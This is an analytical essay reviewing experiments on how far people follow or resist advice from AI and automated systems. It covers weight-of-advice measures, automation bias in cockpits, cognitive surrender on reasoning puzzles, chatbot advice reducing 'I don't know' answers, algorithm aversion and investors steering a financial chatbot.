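# Who leads when people take advice from AI: following, resisting and the feeling of control

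## What it means to lead or to follow a machine

A decision-support system is software that recommends or predicts while a person makes the final decision. Pilots and doctors worked with such systems long before chatbots made them available to anyone with a phone. More than 200 million people a month ask generative AI for financial advice, according to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026). Researchers disagree about who leads in these exchanges, partly because they mean different things by leading.

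Suppose one of those people gets a bonus at work and plans to put 40 per cent of it towards a loan. She asks a chatbot, which recommends 80 per cent and gives reasons, mainly that the loan costs her more in interest than her savings earn. She finds some of this convincing, remembers the holiday she has half promised her children, and pays in 60 per cent. If a friend asked who had decided, she would say she had, and would probably find the question odd.

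She was clearly in control in one sense, because nobody else could move the money. She had the right to decide, which is a matter of permissions. People who design automated systems often secure this right on purpose by keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the machine's output or can overrule it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), which deals with assistants that produce things for their users, points out that keeping the final choice to use such a product does not by itself establish control over the action it carries out.

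Actual influence is the difference between the decision a person makes with the advice and the one the same person would have made without it. In this example it is 20 percentage points, if she would otherwise have stayed at 40. Most of the difficulty in this field comes from not knowing what the person would otherwise have done, since nobody ever observes the same person making the same decision both with and without advice.

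Felt control is a person's sense that a decision was their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that psychologists treat a sense of ownership over one's actions as part of autonomy. It distinguishes this sense from agency (the opportunity and freedom to act on one's choices) and authenticity (having motives of one's own that do not come from manipulation or deception). It also says that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people who work with AI.

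The woman with the bonus kept her right to decide and felt in control, and the chatbot still moved her halfway to its figure. Both can be true because her bank's permissions and her feeling of ownership would have been the same whether she settled on 45 per cent or 80.

*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) reports a similar result for larger decisions. People facing an open choice about their lives met AI-generated avatars of their future selves. Those who met an avatar that spoke for one option shifted towards it at roughly twice the rate of a control group. When the system generated an additional option, 20.0 per cent of participants took it, against 2.7 per cent in the control group. Despite this influence, the groups did not differ significantly in their sense of agency, which rose in all of them. This does not prove that their sense of agency was identical, and people who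 adopt an option they had overlooked may be better off for it. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a discussion of social robots, borrows the term "hidden influence" for cases in which people think their behaviour comes from within when something outside has prompted it.

People sometimes notice that an AI is influencing them. Rahman, Cowan and Desai had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and then rank them again. No ranking was objectively correct. When the AI fitted its arguments to a participant's circumstances and values, 59.2 per cent reconsidered, compared with 35.0 per cent when it didn't, and the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking about doubled. These participants also reported feeling more influenced, although they rated the AI no more correct or trustworthy than the others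 did. Felt control and actual influence may or may not change together, so an experimenter has to measure both.

### The judge-adviser experiment

The standard way to measure influence is an experiment that *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits to Sniezek and Buckley. One participant, the "judge", gives a first answer, sees an adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer. The first answer stands in for the decision the judge would have made alone.

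With numerical answers, the result fits in one ratio:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. For the loan, the first estimate is 40, the advice 80 and the final figure 60, so the weight is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 20/40 = 0.5. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0 and someone who adopts it outright scores 1.

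Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. People moved 32 per cent of the way towards the adviser's estimate when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested good advice. Neither age nor gender made a detectable difference. Bailey and colleagues take 50 per cent as the rational benchmark because the average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than either. By that standard, people generally give advice too little weight.

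However, the benchmark holds only for an adviser about as good as oneself. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives the weight of advice as r / (1 + r) for a person who averages the two estimates according to how precise each seems, where r is the adviser's apparent precision divided by the person's own. A weight of 0.5 means the two seem equally precise (r = 1). A weight of 0.3, a common average in these experiments, means r = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so the person is treating the adviser as less than half as precise as themselves. That weight is too low if the adviser is equally good, and further off if the adviser is better. It may be too high if the adviser is bad.

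The ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the chatbot had recommended 42 per cent and the woman had moved from 40 to 45, her weight would be 5/2, or 2.5, which can't be read as a share. The ratio is negative if she moves away from the advice. If the advice exactly matches her first figure, the ratio is undefined, even though the match may have made her much more confident. Some experimenters therefore also ask people how confident they are before and after the advice, as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) did.

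The average weight people give to advice can also mislead. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, give the example of a judge who ignores the advice in 70 per cent of trials and adopts it completely in the other 30. The mean weight is 0.3, although the judge never compromises. Earlier work by Soll and Larrick had found such a mixture, with weights peaking at 0, 0.5 and 1. When Love and colleagues had 89 people estimate the proportions of two colours on a screen with advice from a machine, simple averaging best described most of them. This matters for who leads, because a person who averages weighs the advice every time, while the judge in the example hands over some decisions entirely.

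### Why agreement is not following

Many decisions, such as whether to order a scan for a patient, have no halfway point. In such cases, how often a person's final decision matches the machine's can be a very inaccurate measure of the machine's influence.

A person judging 100 yes-or-no cases alone might agree with the machine in 70 of them, and in 85 after seeing its advice. The 85 per cent agreement rate can make the person seem to follow the machine more than they do, because 70 of those agreements would have happened anyway. The advice changed 15 decisions out of the 30 it could have changed. A colleague who would agree in 85 cases with or without the advice has the same agreement rate but has not followed the machine at all.

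*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that the final decision matches the machine's recommendation when that recommendation differs from the person's own. In the example, reliance is 15/30, or 0.5. It is undefined when the two recommendations are the same.

The subtraction assumes that nobody abandons an answer after the machine confirms it. That seems safe. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) checked this in a pre-study of only ten students, none of whom changed a decision that the advice matched, so the main experiment showed advice only where it disagreed with the participant. If the person did abandon a few of the 70 agreements, they must have switched to the machine's answer in more than 15 of the other cases to reach a total of 85, and the machine's influence would be larger than the subtraction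 suggests.

Outward agreement can also hide private disagreement. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports an experiment on moral decisions in which participants often agreed aloud with a human majority and then gave a different answer on a private form.

### Right advice, wrong advice

So far nothing has depended on whether the machine was right. Once that comes in, there are four possible outcomes.

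| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Over-reliance is accepting machine advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting machine advice that is right. Both terms describe behaviour, so a person who thoroughly distrusts a system can still over-rely on it, perhaps because they have no time to check.

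Researchers fill in this table in two ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten compared only the final decision with the advice, and another ten also considered the person's first decision. If someone starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong, the first method counts this as over-reliance, even though the advice changed nothing. The second method excludes the case. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this stricter method, counting over-reliance only when someone who was initially right changed their mind after receiving wrong advice. The stricter method is clearly better for studying influence.

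If each case is a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, exactly one of the two is right in each of the 30 disagreements. Suppose the machine is right in 20 and the person in 10, and that 12 of the person's 15 switches were to right advice and 3 to wrong advice. Over-reliance is then 3 out of the 10 cases where the machine was wrong, and under-reliance is 8 out of the 20 where it was right. The person ends up right in 19 of the 30 cases, compared with 10 if they had decided alone and 20 if they had always followed the machine.

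That last figure means that someone can use advice selectively, nearly double their score on the hard cases, and still do slightly worse than someone who follows it blindly. It also shows a weakness in the labels, because blind following would count as over-reliance ten times out of ten. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes grading the strategy instead of the outcome, so that relying on the machine is appropriate when people can expect it to do better than they would, however the single case turns out.

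*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured under-reliance and over-reliance in teams that answered questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started out right. The under-reliance rate was higher, but the two percentages have different bases, so the rates alone don't show which error happened more often.

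Engineers who study cockpits and control rooms use an older pair of terms, commission error and omission error. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, the kind of over-reliance just described. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Both can result from automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own checking. A pilot who overlooks a failing engine because no warning light came on has relied on the machine as much as one who shuts down a healthy engine on a false alarm, but had no advice to accept or reject. The judge-adviser experiment is poorly suited to studying omission errors because, in its usual form, participants always receive advice.

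The design is even harder to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that it requires cleanly separating the person's contribution from the adviser's, whereas a conversation goes back and forth and can shape how a problem is framed before anyone reaches a decision. A person may also accept half of an answer, or accept the argument and reject the conclusion. The influence on the woman with the bonus was easy to measure because she arrived with a figure in mind. If she had simply asked what to do with the money, there would have been no first estimate to subtract, so the formula could not have measured the influence, even though it might have been larger.

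### Four views and where they part

Some argue that people follow machines too readily. They cite decades of work on automation bias and, for chatbots, what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, which means adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny.

Other researchers think resistance is the more common problem. They point to algorithm aversion, in which people choose a human's judgment over that of a better-performing algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake.

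One can also accept that advice influences people strongly and deny that this is a fault. Deference means adopting an adviser's answer because it is the adviser's, without working it out oneself. On this view, deference is sensible when the adviser is right more often than the person being advised.

The remaining view is that a machine can lead before it gives any advice. A recommendation system, the software that selects and ranks the videos, products or posts a person sees, can lead by determining the options, while the person still chooses freely among them and feels free.

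Some of the disagreement is about facts. The first two views make different predictions about how often doctors, judges and officials follow a wrong recommendation in real decisions that bear their names. The defence of deference works only if people notice when an adviser no longer deserves it. It therefore depends on whether they know how far advice has moved them, whether they can still do the task unaided after years of help, and whether any change in how advice is given makes them better judges of it. AI agents, which carry out tasks on instruction, raise a harder problem for every view, because a person may approve the goal but never see most of the decisions. The rest of the disagreement is conceptual, and experiments alone will not settle it. It is about whether someone has been led at all if a machine moved them to a better answer and they would endorse the move on reflection.

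## The view that people follow machines too readily

People who hold this view usually worry that users stop checking a machine that is right most of the time, and so miss the occasions when it is wrong. The idea comes from aviation. Airlines had automated their cockpits largely to reduce human error, but in the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier began to argue that the automation was also causing new errors, which they attributed to automation bias.

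### Errors in the cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer to monitor it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, apparently on the same experiment, describes the task. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge moved into its red zone. For half of them, an automated aid announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told this half that the gauges and the map were always right, but that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions.

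Each student faced 100 events over eight short flights. The aid gave no alert for six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, an omission error rate of 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. On another six events, the aid gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, a commission error rate of 65 per cent. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

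The second result is more surprising, because the correct reading was on the same screen and the students knew it was more reliable. They also underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that 82 per cent of its directives were correct when the true figure was 94, so an exaggerated idea of its accuracy doesn't explain why they obeyed.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the students without it. They got about 11 more right among the 88 events on which the aid worked and about 6 fewer among the 12 on which it failed. If people behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would stop improving their overall score once it failed on roughly one event in five. So these students were right to use the aid, even though they did far worse than the unaided students when it failed. How much those failures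 matter depends on the consequences of missing an event, which in an aircraft can be fatal.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics: blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false alarm of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would confirm a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots were also likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared.

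Skitka found that adding a second person did not significantly reduce either kind of error. She compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which the co-pilot helped to watch the screen while doing multiplication problems. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive made no detectable difference, and nor did telling people that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced obedience to wrong directives from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but people missed as many unannounced events as before.

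### Why people stop checking

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and offered a single account of two problems that researchers had usually studied separately. Complacency here means monitoring an automated system too little. It occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. A student busy with the joystick checks the gauges less often because the aid is supposed to monitor them, and so misses a red gauge when the aid does.

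Automation bias adds a shortcut, in which people follow the machine's directive instead of weighing the evidence. Reading and comparing several gauges takes effort, while following a directive takes very little, and the directive has nearly always been right. Parasuraman and Manzey link automation bias to complacency because in both cases people give too little attention to the information that would reveal the machine's mistake.

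This leaves open whether people fail to look or look and then discount what they see. The pilots' false memories could have arisen either way. A pilot might glance at an indicator and see what the warning had led him to expect, or he might never look and later fill in the gap in his memory. The difference matters for preventing the error, because making the gauges more prominent would help only a pilot who hadn't looked.

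Skitka's steering results fit the attention account rather badly. If the aid had freed attention for other work, the students who had it should have steered better, but she found no significant difference, and both groups reported equal effort. Perhaps the aid did free some attention and the students didn't put it to use. Skitka also had a more social explanation, described in Aviation Today, that people who share a task slack off and feel less responsible for it, and that people tend to obey anything that seems to have authority. In her experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map did make more errors of both kinds.

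People can follow a machine even after seeing it fail, although all these explanations suggest they would become warier. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people to a conference room. For some of them, it stopped on the way and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, the robot was pointing them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through. All of them followed it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* Robinette had expected that those who had seen it fail would not, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016).

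The result is striking, but following the robot was not obviously foolish. The way back led through smoke, and the robot indicated a route that avoided it. People may also think that a robot that gets lost indoors could still direct them correctly to a fire exit. The study had no comparison group that faced the same smoke with a human guide or a plain arrow on the wall, so it is hard to say how much of people's obedience was due to the robot.

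### From monitoring to reasoning

A cockpit aid reports things the pilot could look up, but a chatbot can also supply the reasoning. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that this changes how people think. They distinguish cognitive surrender from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands a machine part of a task and keeps thinking about the rest. Psychologists often divide thought into fast intuition and slow deliberation. Shaw and Nave add AI as a third system, outside the brain, that can inform the other two or replace them.

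In three experiments, 1,372 people solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, giving 9,593 answers in the pooled data. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window or ignore it. Hidden prompts randomly made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

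The table shows the percentage of puzzles that people solved in the first and third experiments. The figures with AI include everyone who had access to it, even people who didn't open the chat.

| | No AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (359 people) | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no reward | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

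In the first experiment, people with access to the AI consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong. They rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for the group without AI, and those who happened to get more puzzles on which the AI was wrong were not significantly less confident. People were more likely to follow wrong advice if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a short intelligence test.

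The figure of 80 per cent overstates the effect of wrong advice, because the AI's wrong answer was the one people were already tempted to give, and many of those who "followed" it would have given it anyway. The published rates allow a rough correction. On puzzles where people had the AI but didn't consult it, they must have been right about 45 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the group without AI. The people who did consult it would therefore have been right about 47 per cent of the time on their own. With wrong advice, they were right at most 20 per cent of the time. Wrong advice thus reduced the number of correct answers by about 27 per 100 consultations, which is a large loss but only a third of what the rate of following suggests.

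The same calculation suggests that people who asked the chatbot were about as good at the puzzles as anyone else, which weakens the objection that the people who ask are those who can't do the puzzle. Self-selection also can't explain the difference between 71.0 and 31.5, because wrong advice was assigned to puzzles at random. Self-selection does affect the rate of following, which covers only people who had chosen to ask.

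In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Unaided scores were 32.6 per cent with the time limit and 46.9 per cent without it. Under the limit, people who consulted the AI at least twice solved 71.3 per cent of puzzles when it was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. People followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3 per cent of consultations) as without it (74.6 per cent). In the pooled data, however, Shaw and Nave find that time pressure favoured surrender over successful correction. This seems to be largely because people in a hurry who rejected the AI's answer more often failed to find the right one themselves.

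In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and entry to a $20 lottery for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice in 42.3 per cent of consultations, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group. Shaw and Nave conclude that motivation and feedback can restore scrutiny. The rejection rates alone would lead me to expect that too, but the table is less encouraging.

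Without AI, the unrewarded group scored 42.4, and wrong advice lowered that by 11.7 points, or 28 per cent. The rewarded group scored higher without AI, at 64.2, but wrong advice lowered its score by a similar proportion, 18.7 points or 29 per cent. These baselines are uncertain because each person solved only one puzzle without AI, but they suggest that some of the rewarded group's extra rejections came from people who knew the answer.

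### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave gave people no credit for admitting they were stuck on a puzzle. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, made such admissions their main outcome. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that online text seldom mentions, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always made up an answer.

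When nothing was at stake, people without AI declined to answer between 17 and 44 per cent of the questions, depending on the experiment, while people with AI declined between 1 and 6 per cent. People with AI were right on 9.2 per cent of questions, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

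In four of the experiments, people chose whether to ask the AI for advice. The last experiment, with 853 people, showed the advice to everyone in the AI groups, so differences between people who ask and people who don't can't explain its results. With the advice shown, "I don't know" answers fell from 35 per cent to 1 per cent, correct answers fell from 27 per cent to 7 per cent, and wrong answers rose from 38 per cent to 92 per cent. Of the 54 extra wrong answers per 100 questions, about 34 replaced an "I don't know" and about 20 replaced an answer that would have been right. Those 20 are evidence against the view that the AI merely filled gaps in people's knowledge.

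Marcoccia and colleagues also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. When the AI's advice was displayed, these participants still declined only 7 per cent of the questions and got 14 per cent right. At those rates they lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for people without AI. Money made people with AI get more answers right and, when asking was optional, ask the AI less often. It also raised refusals a little, with or without AI. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken this effect on refusals, but they found no sign that it did.

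### What the experimenters built in

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in refusals can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. This doesn't follow, because whether delegation is sensible depends on what the person knows, and nobody had told these participants that the AI was bad at films. Someone who thinks an assistant is right more than half the time should bet on its answer under the 10-cent rule, and that belief would be reasonable about many assistants. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether refusals drop as much when the AI is usually right.

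The cockpit experiment is better evidence of a fault in the person, because the students knew they had a perfect source in front of them. Shaw and Nave's puzzles fall somewhere in between. Anyone can check the price of the ball with a little arithmetic, but the test consists of puzzles that people tend not to check. The AI also made the same error that people make on their own, which is probably the hardest kind to notice, so it fooled more people than an implausible price like $40 would have.

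"Surrender" describes how people reach an answer, but the experiments mostly recorded which answer they reached. Shaw and Nave count it whenever someone consults the AI, gets a wrong answer and adopts it, which happened in 73.2 per cent of consultations with wrong advice. With these puzzles, people can also reach the AI's wrong answer on their own. Someone who worked through the puzzle, arrived at 10 cents and then got the same answer from the AI would count as having surrendered, despite having thought about it.

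The assistant got half of the simple puzzles wrong, which makes it much worse than the ones people use. Still, in the first experiment, people with access to it solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 46 per cent without it. Most people get these puzzles wrong on their own, so right advice could help more than wrong advice could harm. In the third experiment, the advantage disappeared among people whose reward gave them a reason to think hard. They solved 63.3 per cent with the AI and 64.2 per cent without it.

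The experimenters dictated GPT-4o's answers, so it matters less that the model dates from 2024 and that newer ones are far more capable. A better model would make fewer errors, but an experiment with one fixed error rate can't show whether people would then catch a smaller share of them, which is what matters for present-day use. Shaw and Nave don't treat surrender as always bad. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, that turning off thought can be good in many instances, and that the worry is about settings such as education and health care.

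### Whether any adviser would do the same

Capraro told IBM that his participants' behaviour looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether", whereas people usually move only part of the way towards a human adviser's answer. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the finding about human advisers comes mostly from judge-adviser experiments with numerical answers. Someone choosing between a green turtle and a blue one cannot move part of the way, and many of Capraro's participants had no first answer to move from. Neither his team nor Shaw and Nave included a comparison group that received the same wrong answers attributed to a human.

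In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) compared guidance presented as coming from humans with guidance presented as coming from AI. They asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or generated by AI. Half the faces were real, and the guidance was right only half the time. Among people who received AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart. Among people who received human guidance, trust in humans made no such difference. Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI guidance may bias people in a way that human guidance does not.

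That finding concerns which people AI guidance misleads, and it doesn't establish that AI guidance misled people more than human guidance did. The two results also rest on different questionnaires, one about attitudes to AI and the other about trust in people. General trust in people may be a poor predictor of whether someone believes an anonymous stranger about faces, so the missing correlation could be due to the questionnaire. The experimenters could assign the source of the guidance but not the attitudes, which may go along with other differences between people.

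Skitka's explanations give some reason to doubt that machines are special, since people also slack off alongside human colleagues and obey human authorities. A student with a human spotter calling out the gauges might have missed just as many problems that the spotter failed to mention. There would still be reason to worry about machines, because few people have a human spotter who is right 94 per cent of the time and available at every hour, and a long run of correct answers makes checking feel like a waste of effort.

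## The view that people resist machine advice

Researchers who think resistance is the more common problem worry about under-reliance, which is harder to notice than over-reliance. If a pilot shuts down a healthy engine on a computer's advice, an incident report will record the mistake. But an admissions officer who overrules a good forecast and rejects an applicant never finds out how that applicant would have done.

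### Discounting advice from anyone

People also resist advice from each other, usually moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) reported this tendency in their review of the field, *Advice taking and decision-making*. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call it egocentric discounting.

Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people give advice less weight than their own opinion because they know the reasons for their opinion but not the adviser's reasons. For example, someone who guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 180 pounds remembers noticing his broad shoulders, but she gets only a number from the adviser.

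This is probably not the whole explanation. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, describes an experiment by Trouche and colleagues, who secretly swapped people's first estimates with the advice. People then favoured the adviser's number, believing it was their own. They couldn't have remembered reasons for choosing that number, although they may have invented some. People are also good at combining estimates when none is their own, so they seem to give an estimate extra weight simply because they think it is theirs.

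People who give every adviser the same weight lose little accuracy when the adviser is only as good as they are, but the loss grows as machines improve. Suppose the person and the machine make independent errors with no consistent bias, and the person always moves a third of the way towards the machine's answer. If the two are equally precise, the person's average squared error is 11 per cent higher than it would be with the best possible weight. If the machine is four times as precise, the best weight is 0.8, and moving only a third of the way more than doubles the average squared error compared with using that weight.

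### After the algorithm errs

Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) argue that algorithms lose theirs especially fast.

In their first study, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer. They used application data on real business students, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model built from the same kind of data also made forecasts. In 15 practice cases, some participants saw their own forecast, the model's and the true result. Others saw the result with only the model's forecast or only their own, and the rest had no practice.

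Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. People who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it. The published test statistics imply that those who had seen both sets of forecasts chose the model roughly 35 to 40 percentage points less often than those who had not seen the model's. Yet the model would have earned participants more, an average of $1.78 compared with $1.38 from their own forecasts. Across all five studies, 83 per cent of the people who saw both sets had seen the model do better than the human.

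However, the model's advantage may have been hard to appreciate. Its average error in the practice cases was 23 percentiles, compared with 27 for the participants, so participants mostly saw a model that was far off, and they were only slightly further off themselves. In two other studies, people ranked American states by their number of departing air passengers, and the model's error was about half theirs. Seeing the model perform still put people off, but the implied gap in the larger study (1,036 participants) was only about 15 points.

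Much of the effect could come from people's reluctance to lose confidence in themselves. In the first study, watching the model lowered confidence in it by about half a point on a five-point scale, while watching their own errors barely affected people's self-confidence. Dietvorst and colleagues also ran a version in which the human forecaster was a stranger, and confidence fell by about 0.2 points for the stranger and 0.4 for the model. People judged the model more harshly than another person, but the gap was smaller than the one between the model and themselves.

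Some of the lost confidence was also justified. In the larger airline study, people who had skipped the practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. People who had seen both sets of forecasts expected about 16 from the model and 9 from themselves, so they had become more realistic but still thought the model was better.

Participants' beliefs about the model don't fully explain their choices. Among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63 per cent bet on it if they hadn't seen it perform and 55 per cent if they had. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

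### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice but told some it came from an algorithm and others it came from people. In one experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds, one pound off the true figure. The table gives the average weight of advice.

| What people estimated | Advice said to come from people | Advice said to come from an algorithm |
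|---|---|---|
| A man's weight (average of past participants, or an algorithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Songs' positions in the charts (275 people, or an algorithm) | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How attractive one stranger would find another (48 people, or an algorithm) | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A man's weight (one other participant, or an algorithm) | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| A visual estimate (one person, or an algorithm using 314 people's estimates) | 0.24 | 0.34 |

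People gave more weight to the algorithm every time, which Logg and colleagues call algorithm appreciation. They asked 119 researchers in their field to predict the result of the attraction experiment, with a chance to win $100 for accuracy. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give human advice 14 points more weight, but people gave the algorithm about 11 points more.

These results count against the idea that people are averse to algorithms as such, but not against the broader view that they use machine advice too little. In the last experiment in the table, participants knew that the algorithm's estimate was based on those of 314 people. The best policy was to move halfway towards a single person's estimate and almost all the way towards the algorithm's. Participants moved further towards the algorithm's estimate than towards the person's, but they fell short of the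 best policy by 66 points with the algorithm and 26 with the person.

### What separates the two results

The two papers have consistent results for algorithms that people haven't yet seen make mistakes. Dietvorst's participants also tended to choose the model, or were roughly indifferent, when they hadn't watched it perform. Logg's participants never learned how accurate the advice had been. People don't always reject a machine after seeing it fail. The evacuees followed a robot that had just broken down, although they had seen only one failure and had to act quickly.

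People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people and no practice cases. 88 per cent chose the algorithm over another participant's forecast, and 66 per cent chose it over their own. Much of what looks like distrust of machines may therefore be attachment to one's own opinion, which would also make people less willing to follow a human adviser.

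The kind of task may matter too. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to an algorithm's. Their own experiments on songs and attraction need not contradict this, because participants were predicting other people's tastes, which they could get wrong. Someone choosing a film for herself has better reason to think the algorithm has missed something.

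Expertise made people less receptive to advice from both people and algorithms. The 70 national security professionals whom Logg and colleagues tested gave little weight to either source, and were less accurate than laypeople who received the algorithm's advice.

These experiments used simple statistical models or mere labels, so it is unclear how far they apply to chatbots. Shaw and Nave's third experiment allows a rough check. Its rewarded participants also learned after each puzzle whether they had been right, so those who consulted the AI could see that it was wrong about half the time. Correct advice closed 47 per cent of the gap between unaided and perfect scores in this group, and 45 per cent in the group without rewards or feedback. The results show no sign that seeing the chatbot err made people reject its correct answers, although the reward may have offset such an effect.

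This could be because people can check the puzzle answers but can't check forecasts in advance. Someone who doubts an answer about the price of a ball can check it and keep it if it is right. With forecasts of students' careers, a person who has lost confidence in the model has little reason to accept one and reject another.

### Investors who steer the machine

With a chatbot, people can resist advice by asking for something different. Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* describes a May 2026 study by Austin Moss, Jacqueline Wegner and Sarah Zechman of investors who did this. The study used records from an American investment adviser whose chat tool ran on ChatGPT models. Between February and June 2024, investors had 3,141 conversations with the tool, which recommended 4,535 portfolios. Investors could ask for changes, and they decided whether to buy. They bought only about 10 per cent of the portfolios,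 so at least five in six conversations ended without a purchase.

Moss and colleagues judged the portfolios by their Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe asset divided by how much the returns fluctuate. Each additional message from the investor was associated with a 2.1 per cent lower ratio over the following two quarters. When an investor named a stock by its ticker, the ratio was 9.5 per cent lower. The difference came from higher risk, not lower returns. Investors steered the AI towards stocks that had recently risen and towards portfolios with fewer stocks.

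The last portfolio in a long conversation also did worse than the first, and the portfolios investors bought did worse than the ones they didn't buy. Financially sophisticated investors could name stocks without harming their results, but they lost about as much as other investors from sending more messages and from choosing among the portfolios.

Nobody randomly assigned investors to interfere more or less, so those who sent many messages may have wanted riskier portfolios from the start. The comparison between the first and last portfolios within a conversation is more convincing, because it removes fixed differences between people. But the first portfolio already reflected the investor's opening request, so it doesn't show what the AI would have recommended on its own.

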